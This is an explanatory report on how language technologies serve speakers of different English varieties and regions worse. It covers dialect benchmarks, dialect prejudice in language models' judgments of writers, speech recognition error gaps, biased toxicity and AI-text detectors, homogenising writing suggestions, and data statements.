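effect of the variety = average of (result for the variety − result for standard English)

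If the system succeeds less often on Indian English versions of the same requests, the English must be the reason. A gap between real customers in Mumbai and Ohio would be harder to interpret, because the customers may also want different things. In a related test, researchers keep the English the same and change the country a question is about.

### Recognising English as English

An early test examined language identifiers, the programs that developers use to pick out English text for a corpus. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, ran four of them on 20,000 American tweets. Using census data on the neighbourhoods that tweets came from, a statistical model had classed half of the sample as typical of African American users and half as typical of white users. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so the right answer was the same for both groups.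 But langid.py, a popular free program, was more than 99.9 percent sure that "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was Danish. ("Den" is "then", and "finna" means "is about to".)

The language of short tweets is harder to identify, so the researchers compared tweets of similar length. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each program identified as English.

| Identifier | African American, up to 5 words | White, up to 5 words | African American, over 15 words | White, over 15 words |
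|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The gaps are mostly small for long tweets, and Twitter's own identifier did better on the African American ones. But about 42 percent of the African American tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer.

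These errors can distort data collection. If an analyst kept only the short tweets that Twitter labelled English, African American opinions would appear 27 percent less often than they should, relative to white ones. A system trained on the remaining tweets would have fewer examples of African American English.

The tweets in the two groups were similar in length but differed in meaning, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. The programs also date from 2017 or earlier.

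### Rewriting standard English by rule

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, matched meaning as well, by writing software that converts standard American English into other varieties. Its 189 rules come from a database in which linguists recorded the grammar of Englishes around the world, and they cover 50 varieties. One rule produces a passive found in Colloquial Singapore English. Given "The parcel was taken by a neighbour", the software

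1. keeps the subject, "the parcel"
2. adds the verb "give"
3. adds whoever did the action, "a neighbour"
4. adds the main verb in its basic form, "take".

The result is "The parcel give a neighbour take". Simpler rules turn "He speaks English" into "He speak English". The software applies a feature every time if the database lists it as obligatory in a variety, 30 percent of the time if it is listed as rare, and never if the variety lacks it.

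Ziems and colleagues tested models in five varieties of English generated by rules, on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, turning questions into database queries, and translating English into German. The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, so they aren't percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Standard American | Chicano | Appalachian | African American | Indian | Singapore |
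|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (RoBERTa) | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| Database queries (T5-3B) | 75.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Translation into German (NLLB-1.3B) | 42.6 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 25.3 |

Ranked by how much performance drops, the varieties fall in the same order on all three tasks. The drop is small for Chicano English, which shares most of its grammar with standard American English, and largest for Singapore English. A mismatch between the dialects of the question and the passage might explain failures on the passage task, but it can't explain the drop on the database task, because a database table has no dialect. Some errors were odd, such as answering a yes-or-no question with a noun when the question lacked "did" or "is".

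Text generated by rules can exaggerate the features of a variety. Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers check their software's output. Most individual rules were at least 95 percent accurate, but Indian English questions often involved several rules at once, and speakers accepted only 66 percent of the rewritten questions. They then corrected or removed the bad changes. RoBERTa scored 77.7 on the corrected set and 76.1 on the uncorrected one, so the uncorrected text overstated the loss by about 40 percent (5.7 points instead of 4.1). Even the corrected questions began as standard American ones, and the rules change only grammar, so a model could pass this test without recognising words such as "prepone" or "go-slow".

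Later studies with newer models found a similar pattern. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) again found the largest drop in performance on Singapore English. It examined three of that variety's features, including missing prepositions and a missing "is" before a noun. Their combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, so developers can't predict the total drop by testing each feature separately. In *Trans-EnV* (2025), models tended to score lower on Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English than on Australian English and the English of southern England, so models can perform worse for some speakers even in wealthy countries.

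### Text that people wrote

The alternative is to use text that speakers wrote themselves. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, combined existing datasets for ten tasks in 281 varieties of many languages. They measured

dialect gap = (score on the standard variety − score on the other variety) ÷ score on the standard variety

By this measure, RoBERTa's gap for Singapore English generated by rules is (81.8 − 68.8) ÷ 81.8, or 16 percent. In *DIALECTBENCH* itself, Jamaican Creole had the lowest score for recognising names, at 0 out of 100, although a creole is further from standard English than any variety Ziems and colleagues tested.

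The text is more natural, but the comparison is less controlled. In the sentence-structure task, the African American English examples are tweets, while the standard English ones probably come from a general collection. A low score on the African American English examples could reflect the difficulty of tweets as much as the dialect.

BESSTIE, a 2025 benchmark by Srirag and colleagues, tests whether models can recognise sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, British and Indian English. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), reports that what models learned from countries where English is mainly a first language transferred poorly to other countries, especially for sarcasm. Sarcasm often depends on local knowledge, so grammar may not be the only problem. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024)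 found that models did better on longer reviews and that results depended heavily on how researchers defined the labels. If Indian reviews were shorter than Australian ones, for example, a model could score lower on them even if it understood both varieties equally well.

Vocabulary needs its own tests. *Far Out* (2026) examines slang in Australian and Indian English, such as "amber fluid" for beer.

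### ChatGPT's replies to ten Englishes

A chatbot's reply can be accurate but insulting. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and checked its replies for ten distinctive features of the sender's variety. The replies kept 78 percent of the features in standard American messages and 72 percent in standard British ones, but only 16 percent in Indian, 13 percent in Nigerian and 2 percent in Jamaican messages.

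The replies also switched to American spelling. About 45 percent of the standard British messages had distinctively British spelling and 4 percent had American spelling, compared with about 5 percent and 33 percent of the replies. So GPT-3.5 usually didn't adapt to users who had already used British spellings such as "colour", a case that Nayeem and Rafiei's test left out.

Native speakers then rated replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, they rated replies to the other eight as 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping, 15 percent more condescending and 9 percent worse at understanding the message. They also rated replies to these eight as 10 percent more respectful, perhaps because some speakers regard standard English as polite. African American English was the only one of the eight whose replies they did not rate as more stereotyping.

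Fleisig and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate the sender's style. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18 percent more stereotyping. Stereotyping rose by 39 percent for the standard varieties and 14 percent for the others. The gap between them shrank because replies to standard English got worse. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

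These differences are less certain than those from matched text. The Nigerian and Indian messages were personal letters, the American and British ones were Reddit posts, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently. The raters came from Prolific, whose workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so many of those who spoke Nigerian English probably lived outside Nigeria.

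### Judging people by their dialect

A model may understand a message perfectly and still think worse of its writer. Linguists study this in people with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard American translations. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The model had to complete a sentence about the person who wrote the tweet, and the researchers calculated

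association = average of log (probability of a word after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3 percent after one version and 0.2 percent after the other, the association is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The prompts did not mention race.

The test covered 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the newest. The adjectives the models associated most strongly with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". The models' adjectives were more negative than the ones Americans had used to describe African Americans in any of four surveys between 1933 and 2012. But when the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, such as "brilliant".

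When matching writers to jobs, the models associated African American English most with cooks, soldiers and guards, and least with psychologists, professors and economists. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

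These rates combine the translated tweets with a second set whose meanings were not matched, so topic may affect the exact percentages, though Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results across the two sets. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages are evidence of a bias that could affect real decisions, but they don't measure how often it does.

Larger models had less difficulty with African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. To examine the effect of training on human feedback, the researchers compared the adjectives that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 associated most strongly with each prompt. They rated these adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for prompts that named African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for prompts that used the dialect without naming them. A company that tested only prompts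 about race could therefore wrongly conclude that it had removed the prejudice.

### Whether newer models still do it

The bias persists in models released in 2025. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions on 35 pairs of texts, and both texts in a pair had the same content. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

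| Judgment | Average change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The change in hireability was statistically significant for 14 models. The result for professional tone is the least worrying, since the ratings might only reflect a convention about office English. Judging the writer less intelligent is harder to excuse. But the evidence is limited, because Törnberg wrote the pairs by systematically applying a list of dialect features, and 35 pairs are a small sample, even with every task repeated 50 times per model. Törnberg also didn't test courtroom verdicts.

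Names had the opposite effect on hiring. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors usually look for but not the dialect bias.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between the ratings of the two versions were generally larger when the models saw both together than when they rated each tweet alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference was about 52 percent larger on average. Recruiters often compare candidates, so tests of one text at a time may understate the bias in hiring. Contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found, naming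 the dialect made the side-by-side gaps larger for two of the models.

Evidence on Nigerian English is weaker. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) used the matched-guise method to ask ten open models about the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Nigerian Pidgin made negative words up to 20 percent more likely, with increases in all three roles. But it also made positive words more likely, and the effects were only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as replacing a liking for red with a liking for blue. The word "foreign" became much more likely for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin.

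The models gave negative words a lower probability for Nigerian Standard English than for standard American English. Abdullah and Orji nevertheless conclude that the models penalise Nigerian Standard English speakers as neighbours and roommates, because they average positive and negative words together, which counts a drop in negative words against the speaker. The separate figures for positive and negative words show no such penalty. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two Nigerians checked them, and they may be more polished than most people's messages.

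### Changing the country in the question

A system can write grammatical English and still give a customer wrong information about her country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) tested models' knowledge of different countries with WorldBench, which asks for national statistics published by the World Bank and changes only the country in the question. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), which reviews earlier benchmarks, errors were more common for lower-income countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

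Other tests broadly agree:

- *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions. Models recalled more about regions with larger economies and higher human development.
- *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model it tested checked claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South.
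- *ListQA* (2026) asks for lists of facts. Models of all families and sizes did worst on Africa and Asia, but South America was among the best regions, so the pattern doesn't simply follow wealth.

These three tests use different questions for different places, and some of the questions may be harder than others. The overall scores can also hide gaps between places. In *ListQA*, 78 percent of the material is North American, so a model could get most of the African questions wrong with little effect on its average.

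Models can also favour some places over others on questions with no factual answer. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked models to rate locations. On factual topics, the ratings had a rank correlation of up to 0.89 with the true figures. On subjective topics such as the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of residents, the models rated poorer places lower, including most of Africa, and the ratings had a correlation of up to 0.70 with socioeconomic conditions. A whole population's morality has no correct rating, so the disparity in those ratings is itself evidence of bias.

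A 2026 follow-up, *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, uses 100 neutral prompts that force a model to choose between regions. Forced choices make preferences easy to compare, but a model that would normally decline to choose may look more biased than it is in practice.

### Whether missing training data is the cause

When two texts differ only in their variety of English, the variety must cause any consistent difference in the output. This doesn't explain why the model responds differently, but too little training text is a plausible reason. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models recall facts better when the topic is more frequent, which could explain some of the gaps between countries.

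Much of the direct evidence is correlational, and some of it is weak. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties from more populous countries, but population is a rough substitute for the amount of text. *Trans-EnV* links low scores for English written in the style of Arabic speakers to the scarcity of Arabic in two training corpora, but a corpus can contain a lot of Arabic and very little English by Arabic speakers. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable a variety was to models and how negatively they judged it, based on only a handful of varieties.

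Another explanation for prejudice, from Hofmann and colleagues, is that the training text contains stereotypes about African American English, including parodies of it. If so, the amount of text is not the main problem, and adding more of the same could make the bias worse.

Changing the training data is a better way to test the cause. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued training three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English, including those of Nigeria, India and Jamaica. The table shows scores on a set of language-understanding tasks in standard English and on the same tasks after software rewrote them in African American English.

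| Model | Standard, before and after | African American, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4, 59.1 | 56.1, 50.3 | 12.3, 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9, 46.6 | 43.2, 38.8 | 9.7, 7.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8, 50.6 | 52.8, 42.3 | 10.0, 8.3 |

All three gaps narrowed, but only because scores in standard English fell further than scores in African American English. On BESSTIE's sarcasm test, Qwen improved from 37.5 to 42.8 while Gemma fell from 34.4 to 12.5. Without a comparison model trained on the same amount of standard English, the effect of the varieties is hard to separate from the effect of extra training. The added text was also much smaller than a corpus such as FineWeb.

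Ziems and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained RoBERTa for the passage task on Singapore English generated by rules. Its score on that variety rose from 68.8 to 80.2, so a lack of suitable training examples had caused most of the loss there. However, RoBERTa is a small, older model, and the same software produced both the training and test questions.

Controlled tests also don't measure how often people write in the ways tested. Fleisig and colleagues looked for ten features in roughly 50 Nigerian letters and found only 44 instances, or about one per letter. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes when a text had more dialect features, so tests that use texts with many features may exaggerate the bias that most writers face. Many people also switch to more standard English when they write to a company. Suppose the delivery system misreads 6 more messages in every 100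 when they contain Nigerian features, and a third of the messages from Lagos contain any. The system would then misread 2 extra messages in every 100 from Lagos.

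## Effects found in products people use

Product tests use people's real speech and writing, with their varied accents, subjects and background noise. They can measure how well a product serves different groups but seldom show why it serves some worse, because companies rarely disclose their training data. Speech recognisers and automatic detectors can cause allocational harm by giving some people worse service or leading to false accusations against them. Writing suggestions and rankings of places are more likely to cause representational harm.

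### Speech recognition in the United States

If the delivery company answers its phones automatically, its system must first turn speech into text. Researchers usually measure mistakes in this step with

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose a customer in Lagos says "I want my parcel next tomorrow" and the system transcribes this as "I want a parcel tomorrow". It has replaced one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 percent. The two errors count equally, although only the missing "next" would send the parcel out a day early.

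In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five systems | 35% | 19% |
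| Microsoft (lowest) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (highest) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, average | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average | 30% | 17% |

An average error rate can hide the worst failures. The error rate was above 50 percent for 23 percent of Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6 percent of white speakers' clips, and a transcript with that many errors is probably useless.

The gap between Black and white speakers seems to come from the part of the systems that interprets sounds, since it was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases. The researchers inferred this without access to the systems' internal parts. Unfamiliar words weren't the cause, since each system's vocabulary included 98 to 99 percent of the words that either group used. Grammar didn't seem to be the main cause either. Public language models had trouble with phrases such as "he a pastor", but on average they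 predicted Black speakers' word sequences better than white speakers'.

One weakness of the comparison is that the Black speakers came from a project in North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, New York, and the white speakers from another project in California. Comparing identical phrases doesn't remove differences in region, microphones or rooms. But error rates also varied within the first project. The median was 38 percent in Princeville, North Carolina, and only 20 percent in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18. Rochester speakers used about a quarter as many features of African American English per word as Princeville speakers. A difference between projects can't explain the gap in error rates between Princeville and Rochester, although the samples of 13 and 21 speakers are small.

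*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) later tested systems from the same companies, except Microsoft, on recordings from one region, the Pacific Northwest. Amazon's system made the fewest errors overall. Some mistakes came from pronunciation, such as transcribing "next" as "neck" when a speaker dropped the final "t", but the researchers found only a few examples of each.

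Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, report that speech recognition failures made African American users feel "othered", a representational harm on top of the poor service. Customers may not learn of the problem in advance. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an audit of what companies disclose about AI risks, rates the five companies' disclosure of the racial gap as absent or incomplete.

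### African and Indian accents

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and free speech recognition systems on English from more than ten African countries. The table shows word error rates for five of the commercial systems.

| System | Read speech | Conversations | Simulated medical consultations, Nigeria | Names, numbers and commands | Call centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
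| Intron Sahara V2 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5% | 12.5% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 23.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.4% | 13.3% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 32.8% | 14.0% | 30.1% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 24.7% | 15.0% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 23.2% |

The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara. Their call-centre test used only 16 private recordings, totalling 48 minutes. In conversations, two free models had slightly lower error rates than Sahara. The other companies' systems did worst on names and numbers, which a delivery company needs to find a parcel.

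Ashungafac and colleagues estimate that speech recognition errors are two to five times as common on African speech as on standard tests, but the recordings differ in material as well as accent. OpenAI's free Whisper-large-v3 got 2 percent of words wrong on audiobooks and 26 percent wrong on African read speech, some of it clinical. It got 16 percent wrong on a standard test of recorded meetings and 13 percent wrong on African conversations.

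Metzger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because in most of their tests people with different accents read the same text. In each of their eight datasets, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate across 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. A newer system could also do much worse than an older one. Meta's MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

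Research on India also finds gaps in speech recognition accuracy. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites a test in which Whisper was significantly less accurate on Indian-accented English than on native speakers' English. It also cites an analysis of 8,740 hours of Indian lectures, in which accuracy varied with the speaker's gender, region and speaking speed. *Voice of India* (2026), which tests recognisers on telephone conversations in Indian languages, found that public benchmarks can make systems look more accurate than they are in real use. It also found that counting only one spelling of each word as correct exaggerates the errors.

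Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of scribes involved English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. In Singapore, patients routinely mix English with languages such as Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and relatives often join the conversation. A clinic there can't assume a scribe will work as well as it did in the published evaluations.

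### Posts flagged as toxic

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets of tweets. Classifiers trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's dialect labeled fewer African American English tweets offensive, so at least part of the problem came from the labels.

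Newer models have not eliminated the bias, as Törnberg's test of general-purpose models showed. But neither study counted the posts that a platform deleted.

Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation of posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR concluded in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed or restricted Arabic posts at a higher rate per user than Hebrew ones. It also judged that Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, partly because they were trained on the decisions of reviewers who didn't know the dialect well. This case is closer to direct evidence of allocational harm, since people lost posts and access to their accounts.

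### Essays flagged as AI-written

Teachers use AI-text detectors to catch students who hand in a chatbot's work. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written.

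Using several detectors doesn't necessarily help. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), in which Liang retells the study, reports that all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays and at least one flagged 89, so a teacher who acted on any single flag would accuse nearly every writer.

The likely reason is that the detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI. Language models tend to choose likely words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT edit the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their word choices sound more native, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. This is unusually direct evidence of a cause, but it concerns the detectors' method more than where their training data came from.

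The original comparison has weaknesses. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, so they don't represent non-native writers in general, and the two groups differed in age and topic. In a larger retest, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But they were made for one exam, so the results are weak evidence about a general detector that a school might buy. Together, the studies indicate that the bias is avoidable, but that a school should test its detector on its own students' writing.

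### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans and randomly chose who would get suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

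With suggestions, the average time per writing task fell 35 percent for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and 30 percent for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with Indians saving up to 85 seconds more than Americans, or up to 30 seconds less.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure is misleading. If two people write 50 words in the same time, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, the second person's score is half the first's. Indians accepted more suggestions, 25 percent of those they saw compared with 19 percent for Americans.

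The paper also reports that Indian writers had to edit suggestions in 63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. But its significance test treats 100 random resamples of the data as new observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points, so this difference is not good evidence of an allocational harm to the Indian writers.

The evidence of a change in what they wrote is better.

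| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Software's accuracy at telling Indian from American writing | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |

The emails contained few references to food or festivals, so the drop for them probably means the suggestions changed style as well as subject. Grammar correction can't explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. The suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unaided writing. Both shifts are small. Essays within each country also became more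 alike, so part of the change may be a move towards the model's style.

The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Three Indians chose sushi with suggestions and none did without them, but these numbers are too small to show that people's choices changed. In the essays on Diwali, writers without suggestions tended to describe particular rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about gifts and family gatherings. Leaving out details of the rituals is a mild representational harm, although it could become more serious if millions of people accept similar suggestions every day.

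### ChatGPT's rankings of places

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They sent 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025, on 311 topics and at scales from countries to neighbourhoods. For each country-level topic, they asked about every pair of 197 countries in both orders, which took 38,612 queries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose the other country both times.

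The model placed every high-income country in the top group for having smarter people and most African countries in the lowest, with Chad last. France came first for both artistic people and bread. These rankings demean whole populations, so the possible harm is representational.

The scores measure how consistently the model prefers one country, but not how strongly. If the model chooses Germany both times, Germany gets the same point whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. The title of the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the rankings alone can't show whether the model's answers are more unequal than the text it learned from.

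The model's instructions also included "You have to pick one", but about 16 percent of country comparisons still ended in a tie or refusal, most often on insulting topics such as stupidity. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT an ordinary question about the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. They acknowledge that forced choices remove this kind of nuance.

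Results can also depend heavily on whether a model is allowed to give a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. The model ranked the countries when it had to choose, but selected "No preference" for every pair when that option was available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise found that 24 models gave neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time when asked for their preferences and allowed to stay neutral.

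However, a neutral option doesn't always remove a bias. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding one rarely changed the measured preference by more than 5 percentage points. When models didn't take the neutral option, they chose much as they had without it. Open-ended questions are also only a partial solution. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that open-ended questions about politics gave more stable results than multiple-choice ones, but that the answers still varied.

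The Oxford rankings are therefore good evidence of the model's associations but weak evidence of what users normally read. Forcing the model to choose between places probably didn't create those associations, since Manvi and colleagues found a similar bias against poorer places when models rated each place on a scale.

### Hidden training data and narrower gaps

Outsiders can't check whether more balanced training data would have prevented most of these problems. Koenecke and colleagues had to reconstruct each system's vocabulary from its transcripts and use public language models in place of the companies' own. The Pacific Northwest study attributes differences between companies to the accents in their training data, but this is an inference from the errors.

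Developers can test whether missing data causes a gap in error rates by retraining the system. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that further training on selected recordings cut a recogniser's error rate on African American English by 7.7 percent and its relative disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9 percent. If the error rate on mainstream American English stayed at 10 errors per 100 words, for example, those figures would fit a fall from 12.5 to about 11.5 on African American English. The missing data had therefore caused part of the gap, but the paper does not establish that customers received the improved system.

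Intron trained Sahara, its commercial speech recognition system, on many varieties of African English. Between the first and second versions, the error rate fell from 20.1 to 13.5 percent on call-centre recordings and from 27.9 to 18.1 percent on medical consultations, but rose from 8.2 to 11.7 percent on names, numbers and commands. Ashungafac and colleagues didn't report Sahara's results on American or British speech, so the size of any remaining gap between those accents and African ones is unknown.

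Among the widely used systems that Metzger and colleagues tested, the gap narrowed significantly for Vietnamese-accented English but was still 10 points for the system that handled that accent best. The gap for Irish English narrowed, then widened again with each of the latest releases. The newest system, which Meta released in November 2025, had a gap of about 9 points, the same as the average since 2021.

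## Remedies for the data and whether they work

Intron trained Sahara on the kinds of speech that other recognisers handled badly. Developers who can't do the same have other options, such as describing a dataset so that buyers know whom it represents, mixing existing text in different proportions or changing the model.

Researchers have measured the effect of only some of these remedies on a system's results. They have before-and-after scores for training on dialect text and for naming a country in the prompt. The evidence for documentation and population-weighted sampling is weaker. Researchers have counted how many papers comply with documentation requirements and compared word frequencies for sampling, but they haven't checked whether either remedy makes systems work better for anyone.

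### Data statements

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a description of the people who produced and annotated it. Bender and Friedman worry that developers use data from one population to build technology for another without noticing. The following example describes an imaginary dataset from the delivery company.

| Part | Entry |
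|---|---|
| Purpose and selection | To test whether the system understands requests in Nigerian English. A random 2,000 of the 31,000 messages that customers in Nigeria sent in March 2026, without names or addresses. |
| Country and variety | Nigeria. Informal written Nigerian English (standard language code en-NG). About one message in eight includes Nigerian Pidgin or Yoruba. |
| Authors | 1,700 customers, 82% in Lagos and 18% in Abuja. Of the 1,050 who answered a survey, 55% were women and the median age was 31. The commonest first languages were Yoruba (47%) and Igbo (28%). |
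| Annotators | Six graduates living in Lagos, four women and two men, aged 24 to 41. All grew up in Nigeria and speak Yoruba or Igbo as a first language. |
| Situation | Typed on phones, mostly to ask about a late parcel or a refund. |
| Known gaps | No rural customers, and nobody who complains only by phone. |

A developer could see from this that a good score on the dataset is little evidence that a system would work well for farmers in northern Nigeria, many of whom speak Hausa. *Data Statements for NLP*, a summary of the scheme, explains that authors can also write a short prose version, which should introduce the full statement, not replace it.

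A data statement describes a dataset but doesn't change what is in it. Bender and Friedman argue that the description leads to more precise claims about where a result applies, and so to better engineering. This is plausible, but they don't test it. A test would compare the systems that developers build with and without data statements. Data statements also suit small datasets better than web corpora, whose makers can't survey the people who wrote billions of pages.

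### Naming the language

A much smaller request is for researchers to name the language they studied. The linguist Emily Bender asked for this in 2011 and repeated it in a 2019 blog post as "Always name the language(s) you're working on", now known as the Bender rule. If a paper on English doesn't mention English, readers may assume its method works for any language. Bender also argues that reviewers treat work on other languages as narrow and therefore less important.

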